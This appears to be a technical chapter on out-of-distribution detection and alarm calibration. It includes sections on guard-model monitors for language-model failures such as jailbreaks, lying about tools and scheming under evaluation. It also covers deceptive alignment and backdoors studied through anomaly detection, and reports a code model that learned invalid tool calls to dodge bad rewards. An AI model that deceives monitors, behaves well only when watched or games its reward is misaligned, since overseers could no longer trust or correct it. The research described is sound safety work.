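A biased coin shows why a point at the centre of a distribution can be unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence is about 10^95 times as likely as any particular sequence with 900 heads. But there are so many sequences with roughly 900 heads that almost every real run is one of them. A run of 1,000 heads would be a good reason to suspect a different coin. A detector could therefore flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. However, Li and colleagues, whose argument the next part covers, point out that there are several notions of what is typical, and that choosing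 among them can be arbitrary.

Li and colleagues report that a diffusion transformer, a much newer type of image generator than these models, can also fail badly at the task.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix OOD detection that relies on an ordinary classifier. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. A confidence-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another source.

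By Bayes' rule, that probability increases with

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and a model of the training distribution supplies only p(x). Their simplest example uses single numbers. Ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs finds −2 and 2 equally improbable, although 2 is far more likely to be foreign. Its likelihood gives an AUC of about 0.86. Simply flagging the larger numbers gives 0.92, but only someone who knows where the foreign inputs lie would choose that rule.

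Real features pose the same problem in hundreds of dimensions. Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and kept only the directions in feature space that were best for detecting a given out-of-distribution dataset. This raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one dataset made the others harder to detect, so a builder who doesn't know which inputs to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

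They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images, and even this could not fully separate the harder collections. They regard its remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better. An ordinary detector, however, has no foreign examples to learn from.

Confidence-based scores can also fail. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and a classifier is rightly unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUC was only about 0.6. The same scores were close to chance on pictures of striped textures, which the classifiers labelled as confidently as ordinary photographs.

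The usual remedies helped only in part:

- Training a model to be unsure about a set of foreign images improved detection on most benchmarks, but cost over 10% in accuracy on ordinary objects with altered appearance.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for foreign inputs like those in training. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
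- Measuring uncertainty about the model's own parameters became less useful as the training set grew, because more data make the parameters more certain even if the data contain no lions.
- Larger models learned more of the distinguishing features, but slowly. The largest they tried still had an error of over 5% that they attributed to indistinguishable features.

### Replies to the argument

Some apparent failures come from the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a detector for scanned documents had an AUC of 0.326 on memos, which the benchmark counted as OOD. An AUC this far below chance means that the detector rated memos as more normal than ordinary documents, which was correct because the model's training set contained memos. After Balachandran deleted them and retrained the model, the AUC was 0.911. An AUC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason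 to check whether the "foreign" class is in the reference set.

But Balachandran presents this as a complement to the argument, not a rebuttal. In 19 settings without the flaw, a classifier given labelled examples of both kinds separated them with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The model's responses contained the necessary information, but the detectors could not identify which part of it was relevant.

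Other researchers have kept improving the scores. *CORE* (2026) attributes the uneven results of earlier methods to the way they mix two signals. It splits a classifier's features into a part that determines confidence and a remainder, scores each separately and adds the two scores. This method had the highest average AUC (0.849) across five model-dataset pairs and ranked first on three of them. Li and colleagues had tried simpler ways of combining signals, which did not help consistently.

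A method's good average performance may not carry over to another model either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detection methods on 56 image models and attributed more than 20% of the variance in performance to the particular pairing of model and method. Training techniques that made a model more accurate sometimes made detection worse. Builders should therefore test a method on the model they will use.

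A warning system may not need to identify the source. Guérin and colleagues judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch, and low confidence is a sensible signal by that standard. A photograph that shows two of ImageNet's classes is a false alarm for a detector of foreign images, but its correct label is unclear, so asking a person may be the right response. Low confidence doesn't help with the lion or the striped textures, because the classifier is confident and wrong about them.

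### Unforeseen failures of language models

With language models, it is also hard in practice to find a test input that is truly out of distribution. Companies often run an assistant alongside a *guard model*, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have learned from vast collections of safety data, so a tester would have to find entirely new kinds of failure to challenge them. Developers would then probably add those failures to the next round of training, and the test would soon be out of date.

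*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training its own guard models on a restricted set of data. The training data in its benchmark, MOOD, consists of about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, plus general instruction-following examples. It leaves out seven known kinds of failure, which serve as the test sets. When a language model checked samples of the training data for these failures, it usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

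The seven kinds may still occur in the web text used to pretrain the underlying models. But Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly in later training, so leaving them out of that training still resembles a real blind spot. For example, every function call in their training data succeeds, in conversations labelled "safe". In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model tends to mistake this for another safe function call.

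They then added an OOD score to the guard model's score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They used the largest weight λ that did not reduce detection of unsafe conversations like those in training, so setting it required no examples of the new failures. The OOD score was perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations, or the average of the two after rescaling. The table gives detection rates for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

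| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (behaving differently under evaluation) | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
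| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper reports that the average detection rate rises from 39% to 45%. These averages match the individual detection rates only if they include an eighth set, made up of unsafe conversations like those in training. The guard model alone already caught 91% of that set. Over the seven new kinds of failure, using both scores raises the average from 31% to 39%.

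Perplexity detects flattery fairly well because many of the words are unusual. It does badly on a short lie about a tool because averaging over a long conversation hides the few odd tokens. The Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative improvement where the activations lay far from the line along which ordinary safe and unsafe conversations vary. But no method caught even a fifth of the cases of insecure code or deception about tools.

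Feng and colleagues also compared OOD detection with using a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination of a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model and an OOD score matched or outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. More varied training data were not a reliable substitute for OOD detection either. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven new kinds of failure and tested it on the remaining one. For most kinds, it caught about as many cases as separate models, each trained on one of the six, did together.

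Extra false alarms are rare only as long as safe conversations resemble the training data. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own but 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set reduced this to 7.6%, and the published average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. A developer can fix such false alarms quickly, but only after someone notices each new kind and confirms that the conversations are harmless.

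### Ordinary inputs handled for unusual reasons

An input and the model's answer can both look ordinary even though the model produced the answer for reasons that played no part in training. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for such cases in the model's internal workings. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the strategy in a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

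A standard example in this work is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. In training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later the system considers a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and tapes a picture of it over the lens. It again predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and a person who sees only the prediction has no reason to object. Christiano's strategy is roughly the following:

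1. Collect situations in which people are sure that the diamond is safe.
2. Explain which internal mechanism makes the model predict a diamond on the screen in those situations.
3. For each new plan, check whether the same mechanism accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

Nobody has to anticipate the picture over the lens, because anything other than the normal explanation triggers the alarm. The second step is the hardest because explaining a large network this fully is an unsolved problem. Experiments usually look for statistical outliers in the network's activations instead.

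Christiano's strategy is also relevant to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Researchers often compare this with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger, such as a code word. For a deceptively aligned model, the trigger would be evidence that nobody is checking it any longer. In both cases, the model passes tests that don't include the trigger, and the trigger may look like an ordinary input. The analogy is useful because researchers can plant a backdoor themselves and measure whether a detector finds it.

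Testing anomaly detectors on planted backdoors may make the problem look easier than it is. A planted backdoor can consist of a mechanism that stays inactive on ordinary inputs, so its activation is an anomaly. A deceptively aligned model might instead check every training input for signs of oversight and behave well each time based on the result. The same mechanism would then be active before and after the model's behaviour changed, and a detector would have to detect a change in the mechanism's result alone.

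Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a known hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others such as "Bob". They fitted the detectors to activations from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested the detectors on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a name it had seen.

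The table gives the average AUC over the detectors they tried, for some of the ten kinds of question:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
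| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 (quirk not learned) |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. Three of Llama's low scores are uninformative because the model behaved the same way for both groups of names on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect. Llama did learn the quirk for populations and sentiment, but the average detector was still close to chance on them. Another problem is that nearly all the easy population and science questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so ordinary test questions also differed sharply from the reference data.

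The most encouraging result is that the detector could often distinguish the two modes even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so the output gives no clue. The Mahalanobis distance of Mistral's activations had an AUC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where the answers differ. However, the detector may have picked up the model's representation of which character was speaking instead of the faulty reasoning itself.

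Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. Running several detectors would not necessarily help. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another activation-based method, so the two tended to fail on the same tasks. Detectors based on how strongly each part of the network influenced the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation-based ones did not improve the results.

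## Setting the alarm threshold and checking that the test works

Most of the methods described so far produce a score, and the builder has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. For a frozen model, the builder can choose a tolerable false alarm rate and find the threshold that gives that rate on a sample of ordinary inputs.

### Calibrating on inputs the model has not seen

1. Before training, set aside a random sample of inputs from the training distribution. This is the *calibration set*.
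2. Train the model and fit the detector on the rest.
3. Score every calibration input.
4. For a false alarm rate of 1%, put the threshold at the score that 1% of the calibration inputs exceed.

If the model is already in use, the builder can collect new inputs from the same source instead, as long as nobody has trained the model on them.

Calibrating the threshold on training data causes too many false alarms on ordinary new inputs. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* that models tend to be more confident on their training data. Suppose the cat classifier gives 99% of its training photographs a confidence above 0.9. An alarm that goes off for anything lower then appears to have a false alarm rate of 1%, but if 6% of new house-cat photographs fall below 0.9, the real rate is 6%. With nearest-neighbour distance, every training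 photograph scores zero, so the alarm would go off for nearly every new one.

### The conformal p-value

The *conformal p-value* expresses a new input's score as a rank among the calibration scores. For scores where higher means more suspicious, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give it as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

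where n is the size of the calibration set. If n is 999 and four calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The alarm goes off when p is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate.

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any detector, even one that assigns scores at random, so the guarantee covers only false alarms. With α set to 1%, a random detector would also detect 1% of out-of-distribution inputs.

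The argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but successive frames from the robot's camera do not.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, a 2026 physics paper, gives an example of a violation. Physicists who search for a new particle in one range of measurements often calibrate on collisions from neighbouring ranges. When the researchers did this on benchmark data, ordinary collisions received small p-values too often. Calibrating on half of the ordinary collisions from the search range fixed the problem, and 4.5% of the other half then had p-values below 0.05. Physicists can't do this in a real search because they don't know in advance which collisions in that range are ordinary.

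Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the actual false alarm rate varies between sets. For scores without ties, it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 calibration inputs and an α of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, so a builder could easily end up with a rate of 0.7% or 1.4%. The paper also gives a correction that makes the p-values valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the test detects fewer outliers.

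The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. If 2% of the cat photographs show a Sphynx, an alarm that flags half of those and no other breed has an overall false alarm rate of 1%. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which applies the method to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, reports a similar problem. At a threshold of 5%, the false alarm rate among inputs with high anomaly scores was closer to 25%.

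One remedy is to calibrate each predicted class separately, so that the detector compares a photograph labelled "Sphynx" only with calibration photographs that received the same label. But this leaves fewer calibration photographs for each comparison. If a class has 50, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so an alarm set at 1% could never go off for that class.

### How many alarms are right

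Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its alarm flags 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 80 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,079 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms (about 7%) are right. An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is unfamiliar by 80%/1%, or 80, but those odds start at only 1 to 999. The factor of 80 corresponds to the factor 1/M for a lookup.

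The people who answer the alarms care about the share that are false. Its expected value is the *false discovery rate*, and the standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m inputs and a target share q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

About mt familiar inputs will have p-values below a threshold of t by chance. If the procedure flags k inputs, the share of false alarms is about mt/k, and the second step keeps that share at or below q.

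Ordinary conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores are unusually low, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works despite this, again on average over calibration sets. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues, the target for the share of alarms that are false was 20%. The actual share was 18%, and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

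The assistant would need a much better detector to reach that target. The procedure can flag 100 of 100,000 inputs only if the hundredth-smallest p-value is at most 0.0002. The detector would have to catch 80 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs while flagging only 20 familiar ones, a false alarm rate of 0.02%. It would also need at least 4,999 calibration inputs, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 999, about 100 familiar inputs would typically share the lowest value, 0.001. Even if all 100 unfamiliar inputs also had that value, about half the alarms would be false, so the procedure would usually flag nothing.

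The procedure also has to wait for a whole batch of inputs. Some versions decide on each input as it arrives, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative in practice. The false discovery rate is an average, so the share of alarms that are false on a particular day can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the actual share that hold at all thresholds simultaneously.

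### Testing a batch instead of a single input

A gradual change can be invisible in any one input. If a camera's lens slowly clouds over, each photograph may still look normal, but a thousand of them will be hazier on average than a thousand from last year. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compare ways of detecting such changes. One of them trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones:

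1. Split the old inputs and the new inputs into halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half of each.
3. Test it on the other halves, with equal numbers of old and new inputs.
4. Check whether its accuracy differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

If the classifier gets 540 out of 1,000 right, the probability that random guessing would give a result at least that far from 500 is about 1%. In one set of experiments, however, comparing the distributions of the original model's outputs on old and new inputs was the most sensitive approach.

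Such a test cannot identify which input is unfamiliar, and one lion among a thousand cats would hardly affect its result. A detected change may also be harmless. To check, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, then seeing whether the original model gets them right.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses the model's confidence instead. The method sets thresholds that a known share of familiar inputs, such as 90%, should pass, and raises an alarm if too few of the latest inputs pass. Because the method stores only ten thresholds and their limits, the time for each check doesn't grow with the amount of old data.

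Fisher's method, a common way to combine the conformal p-values of a batch, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. They aren't, so the method can raise far more false alarms than intended. Bates and colleagues calculate that with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has an average rate of 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. They provide a corrected version of the method.

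### Checks before the alarm goes into use

The builder should run four checks on data that played no part in setting up the detector:

| Check | What a working alarm gives | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs from the same source | The chosen false alarm rate, with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Too many small p-values |
| Inputs from a later period | The same | A false alarm rate that rises with time |
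| Deliberately foreign inputs of several kinds | A high detection rate on every kind | A kind that mostly passes, even if the average is good |
| A simple classifier that sees the data but not the model | The classifier separates familiar from foreign test inputs much less well than the detector does | The classifier does as well as the detector |

Too many small p-values on fresh inputs often mean that the calibration set contains training data, or that the builder prepared the calibration and fresh inputs differently. With 999 calibration inputs and an α of 1%, a builder should expect about 100 alarms on 10,000 fresh inputs. Normal variation could raise the count to 150, but a count of 300 would be unusual.

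If only the later inputs cause too many alarms, the source has probably changed or the detector is reacting to something like a timestamp. (A later section covers calibration when the data keep changing.)

The foreign inputs should include crude ones. *In or Out?* (2023) proposes 17 "unit tests" for ImageNet detectors, each with 400 simple artificial images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and a strong detector should fail none. Some detectors handled most single-colour images correctly but failed completely on black ones, which a camera with a covered lens could produce. The builder should also include harmless inputs of new kinds, since the Swahili conversations described earlier caused false alarms that ordinary test data would not have revealed.

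Inputs chosen as foreign may also appear in the training data, so they are worth checking. Researchers often use the Places image collection as foreign data for ImageNet, but *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) shows a Places image that duplicates one in ImageNet. The paper also finds that the best detector depends on the training data.

The simple classifier checks for the flaw in the membership studies described earlier, where the two sets of inputs came from different sources. If the lion photographs all had a higher resolution than the cat photographs, for example, file size alone could separate them, and a high score would be little evidence of how the detector would handle a lion photographed with a phone. The builder should match the two sets on whatever features the classifier used, then test the detector again.

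### Detectors tuned on one kind of foreign input

Many detectors have settings that the builder tunes on examples of out-of-distribution inputs. Testing such a detector on more examples of the same kind exaggerates how well it will detect other kinds. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured this in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, using three datasets at a time. They took ordinary inputs from one dataset, tuned the detector on a second and tested it on a third.

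A network trained directly to separate the first two datasets did so almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the third averaged only 68% over 308 combinations of three datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the other methods averaged less than 80%. In general, the more freely a method could adapt to its foreign examples, the more the usual two-dataset test overstated its accuracy. These experiments used image classifiers that are now old.

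Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found the same problem with 11 ImageNet models, including several recent designs, and six CIFAR-100 models. They fitted each detector in two ways. The usual way is to fit it on half of a foreign collection and test it on the other half. The stricter way is to fit it on other foreign collections and use the test collection only for testing. The table gives the average AUC.

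| What the builder fits on foreign images | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, strict | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weights for all the model's features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that did best in the usual test did worse on new collections than the detector with no fitting. On ImageNet, fitting all the features still helped on new collections, but only about a quarter as much as in the usual test.

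Lee and Kang explain that such detectors learn to recognise a particular collection. A detector fitted on lions, for example, might learn that foreign images have features close to those of Abyssinians, which would not help it detect raccoons. To test this, they fitted detectors on each image's distances from the average features of every class. The usual test overstated the AUC by 0.08 on ImageNet and 0.17 on CIFAR-100 when the distances were in class order. Sorting them by size, which hides which class each belongs to, reduced the overstatement to 0.03 and 0.07.

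For a linear detector, they derive a formula for the loss in separation, measured in standard deviations:

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

Here Δ is the shift from the average ordinary input to the average input in the new collection, and θ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the collections used for fitting. If Δ has a length of 3, the loss is 0.3 when cos θ is 0.9 and 1.8 when cos θ is 0.4. The formula closely predicted the measured losses on ImageNet, but a builder can apply it only to foreign inputs that are already available.

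Tuning a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this exaggeration, but it barely improved the AUC. The choice of collection can also change how detectors rank, as Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. They suggest retraining the classifier without some of its classes, such as Sphynxes for the cat company, and using those classes as the foreign examples. For detectors with many settings, they report that this works better than tuning on random noise or slightly altered images. But when Lee and Kang used the method to set one constant on CIFAR-100, the result was worse than with no tuning, and the chosen value varied about tenfold depending on which classes they left out.

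A builder who does fit a detector on foreign examples should therefore keep at least one entire source of them for the final test.

### Choosing a response

An alarm is worth acting on if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is wrong given an alarm, W the cost of a wrong answer and I the cost of an interruption. Interrupting pays when

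qW > I.

If the model in the assistant example is wrong on every unfamiliar input and right on every familiar one, q is about 0.074, so a wrong answer has to be at least 13.5 times as bad as an interruption.

Abstaining suits cases where trying again is easy and going without an answer does little harm. If the cat classifier returns "don't know", the owner can take another photograph or do without an answer.

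Asking a person makes sense when a wrong answer would do serious harm and there is time to wait, as when someone asks the assistant about the dose of a medicine. More alarms mean more work for the people who check them. At two minutes each, 1,079 alarms a day would take about 36 hours of work. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that many false alarms also lead to alert fatigue and erode trust in the system. If people start to dismiss alarms without looking, the genuine ones no longer prevent harm.

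When a wrong action would be harmful and nobody can respond in time, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping the warehouse robot. Each false alarm then interrupts work. The fallback must also be safe in situations the builder did not foresee. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit may make matters worse. A builder can reserve the most disruptive response for the strongest evidence. For example, the robot could slow down when p is at most 0.01, and stop and call for help only when p is at most 0.001.

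## Why the test is poorly defined for a system that keeps learning

The methods described so far assume that training has ended, so the training set is fixed and an input is either in it or not. For an online learner, which keeps training while in use, "the training data" can mean several different collections, and the same input can be in some of them but not others.

### The online protocol

The standard model of online learning comes from Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. Learning takes place in a sequence of trials, and each trial has the same order of events:

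1. The learner receives an input.
2. It predicts the right answer.
3. It receives feedback on whether the prediction was correct and, if necessary, changes its rule.

Littlestone contrasts online learning with learning in two phases, where the learner changes only during training and only its mistakes after training count. Membership tests were made for two-phase learners. In the online setting "there is no separate set of training examples", because the learner is tested on each input and then trains on it.

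One of Littlestone's algorithms starts with a finite list of candidate rules. It predicts by majority vote and then deletes every rule that gave the wrong answer. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, so a learner with eight candidates makes at most three mistakes, provided one of the eight is right. This limit holds for any inputs in any order, even if an adversary chooses them. This model of learning therefore needs no training distribution, and without one, no input can be out of distribution.

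### Four readings of "the training data"

Suppose the warehouse robot learns to predict how much energy a trip will take. Before release, its developers train it on 1,000 trips with one crate along flat aisles and one trip with one crate up a ramp. On its first trip after release, it carries three crates up the ramp, measures the energy used and updates itself. It then makes 500 trips along flat aisles. If it is now about to carry three crates up the ramp again, was this input in the training data?

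| Reading | What the test consults | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The initial data | The 1,001 trips before release | Absent |
| Everything seen so far | All 1,502 trips | Present |
| A recent window | The last 100 trips | Absent |
| What the learner still retains | The weight of past trips in its current predictions | A matter of degree, and here very little |

The developers checked the initial data, but a test against that data would keep flagging heavy ramp trips even if the robot made one every day.

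The second reading fits the formal theory best. *Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory* (Gavaldá, López-Valdés and colleagues, 2010) defines an online learner as an algorithm that receives each new example together with all earlier ones and their correct answers. In practice, a learner may keep only its current parameters, and Littlestone recommends algorithms that don't need to go back to stored examples. A record of every past input can then include some that no longer have much effect on the learner.

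A window of recent inputs suits a learner that adapts to current conditions, but someone has to choose its length, and the length can change the result. With a window of 1,000 trips instead of 100, the test would classify the ramp trip as "present".

Retention is closest to what the user of an alarm cares about, since an example the learner has lost can't help it now. But people can't look up whether a learner retains an example, as they could with a set of records. They have to measure retention, which gives a number rather than a yes or no.

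### Working out retention for a linear learner

For a simple enough learner, this number can be calculated by hand. Write each trip as x = (x₁, x₂), the number of crates carried along the flat and the number carried up the ramp. The robot assumes that the energy used is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus some random variation, and estimates w₁ and w₂ by least squares. Its uncertainty depends on the matrix A, which is the sum of xxᵀ over past trips. The 1,000 flat trips each add 1 to the first diagonal entry, and the ramp trip adds 1 to the second, so

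A = diag(1000, 1).

The unfamiliarity of a new trip is

h = xᵀA⁻¹x.

This is the variance of the robot's prediction for x, measured in units of the random variation in a single trip. For three crates up the ramp, x = (0, 3) and

h = 0²/1000 + 3²/1 = 9.

The robot has measured the ramp only once, with one crate. To estimate for three crates on the ramp, it multiplies that measurement by three, which also triples the error and makes the variance nine times as large. For three crates along the flat, h is only 9/1000. Neither trip is in the initial log, so a lookup would flag both.

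When the robot makes the ramp trip and updates on it, xxᵀ adds 9 to the second entry. A becomes diag(1000, 10), and h falls to 9/10, or 0.9. The general rule follows from the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of a matrix after such an addition:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹/(1 + h).

Multiplying by xᵀ on the left and x on the right gives

h − h²/(1 + h) = h/(1 + h).

With h = 9, this is again 0.9.

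Motors and batteries wear, so suppose that from then on the robot discounts old data by a factor of 0.99 at every trip. For each new trip z, it replaces A with 0.99A + zzᵀ. The next 500 trips are all along the flat, so they add nothing to the second entry, which shrinks to

10 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10 × 0.00657 = 0.0657.

The unfamiliarity of the heavy ramp trip is now 9/0.0657, or about 137. That is 15 times what it was before the robot first made the trip, even though the trip is on record.

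The robot's estimate of w₂ is the same as it was 500 trips ago, because the flat trips since then have not affected it, but the evidence behind it now carries less weight. When the robot updates on an input, it corrects its prediction for that input by a fraction h/(1 + h) of the error. A second heavy ramp trip straight after the first would have corrected 47% of the error. After 500 flat trips, the correction is over 99%, so the new measurement almost replaces the old ones.

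The old trip still has some effect, however. Without it, the second entry would have shrunk from 1 instead of 10, and h would be about 1,370 instead of 137. What the learner retains could be measured either by this tenfold difference, which shows that the trip left a trace, or by the remaining uncertainty of 137, which bears on whether the robot can rely on its prediction.

### When the test runs, and what one exposure teaches

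A lookup that runs after the robot has logged an input will always find it. The linear learner has the same problem, because updating on an input changes its score from h to h/(1 + h), which is always less than 1. An alarm set to go off when the score is above 1 would go off on the first heavy ramp trip if it ran before the update. After the update, it could never go off, however large h was.

The test therefore has to run before the update, but that is not always enough. When the robot comes across a spilled pallet, the first camera frame has no match in the training data, so the test raises an alarm. The frame is then added to the data. A tenth of a second later, the second frame matches it and the alarm stops, even though the robot has learned nothing about the pallet.

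Even an update that uses the right answer may teach the learner very little. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, analyze a learner that estimates an average by gradient descent. After one update on an input, the loss on that input is (1 − 2η)² times its previous value, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the loss is still 96% of its previous value. The input now counts as a member of the training data, though the learner has hardly changed. Yet a tester who knows the step size and has the model from before and after the update can identify the input with certainty, because another random input would almost never have exactly that ratio of losses.

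An input can also leave an online learner unchanged. Littlestone describes a version of the majority-vote algorithm that deletes rules only after a mistake, and proves the same limit on mistakes for it. Suppose six of the eight rules answer "yes" to an input, and "yes" is correct. The original version deletes the two that were wrong. The second version keeps all eight because the majority was right, so its state is the same as if the input had never arrived.

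Online learners often get no feedback to learn from. If the cat-breed classifier updated itself on its users' corrections, it would learn nothing from a lion photograph that a user left uncorrected. A log of inputs would still contain the photograph, so a lookup would accept the next lion. For a match to indicate that the system learned from an input, its builder should at least log inputs that came with an answer separately from the rest.

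### A model retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains some of its language models on how people respond to them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe the process for Composer, a model that writes and edits code:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
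2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights to favour what earned a high reward.
4. Run the new version through a set of tests, and release it if it has not become noticeably worse.

One round takes about five hours, so users can meet several versions of the model in a day.

Composer's developers originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn it a bad reward. While this lasted, the requests the model handled worst were especially likely to be missing from its training data, though they would still have been in a log of everything users had sent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

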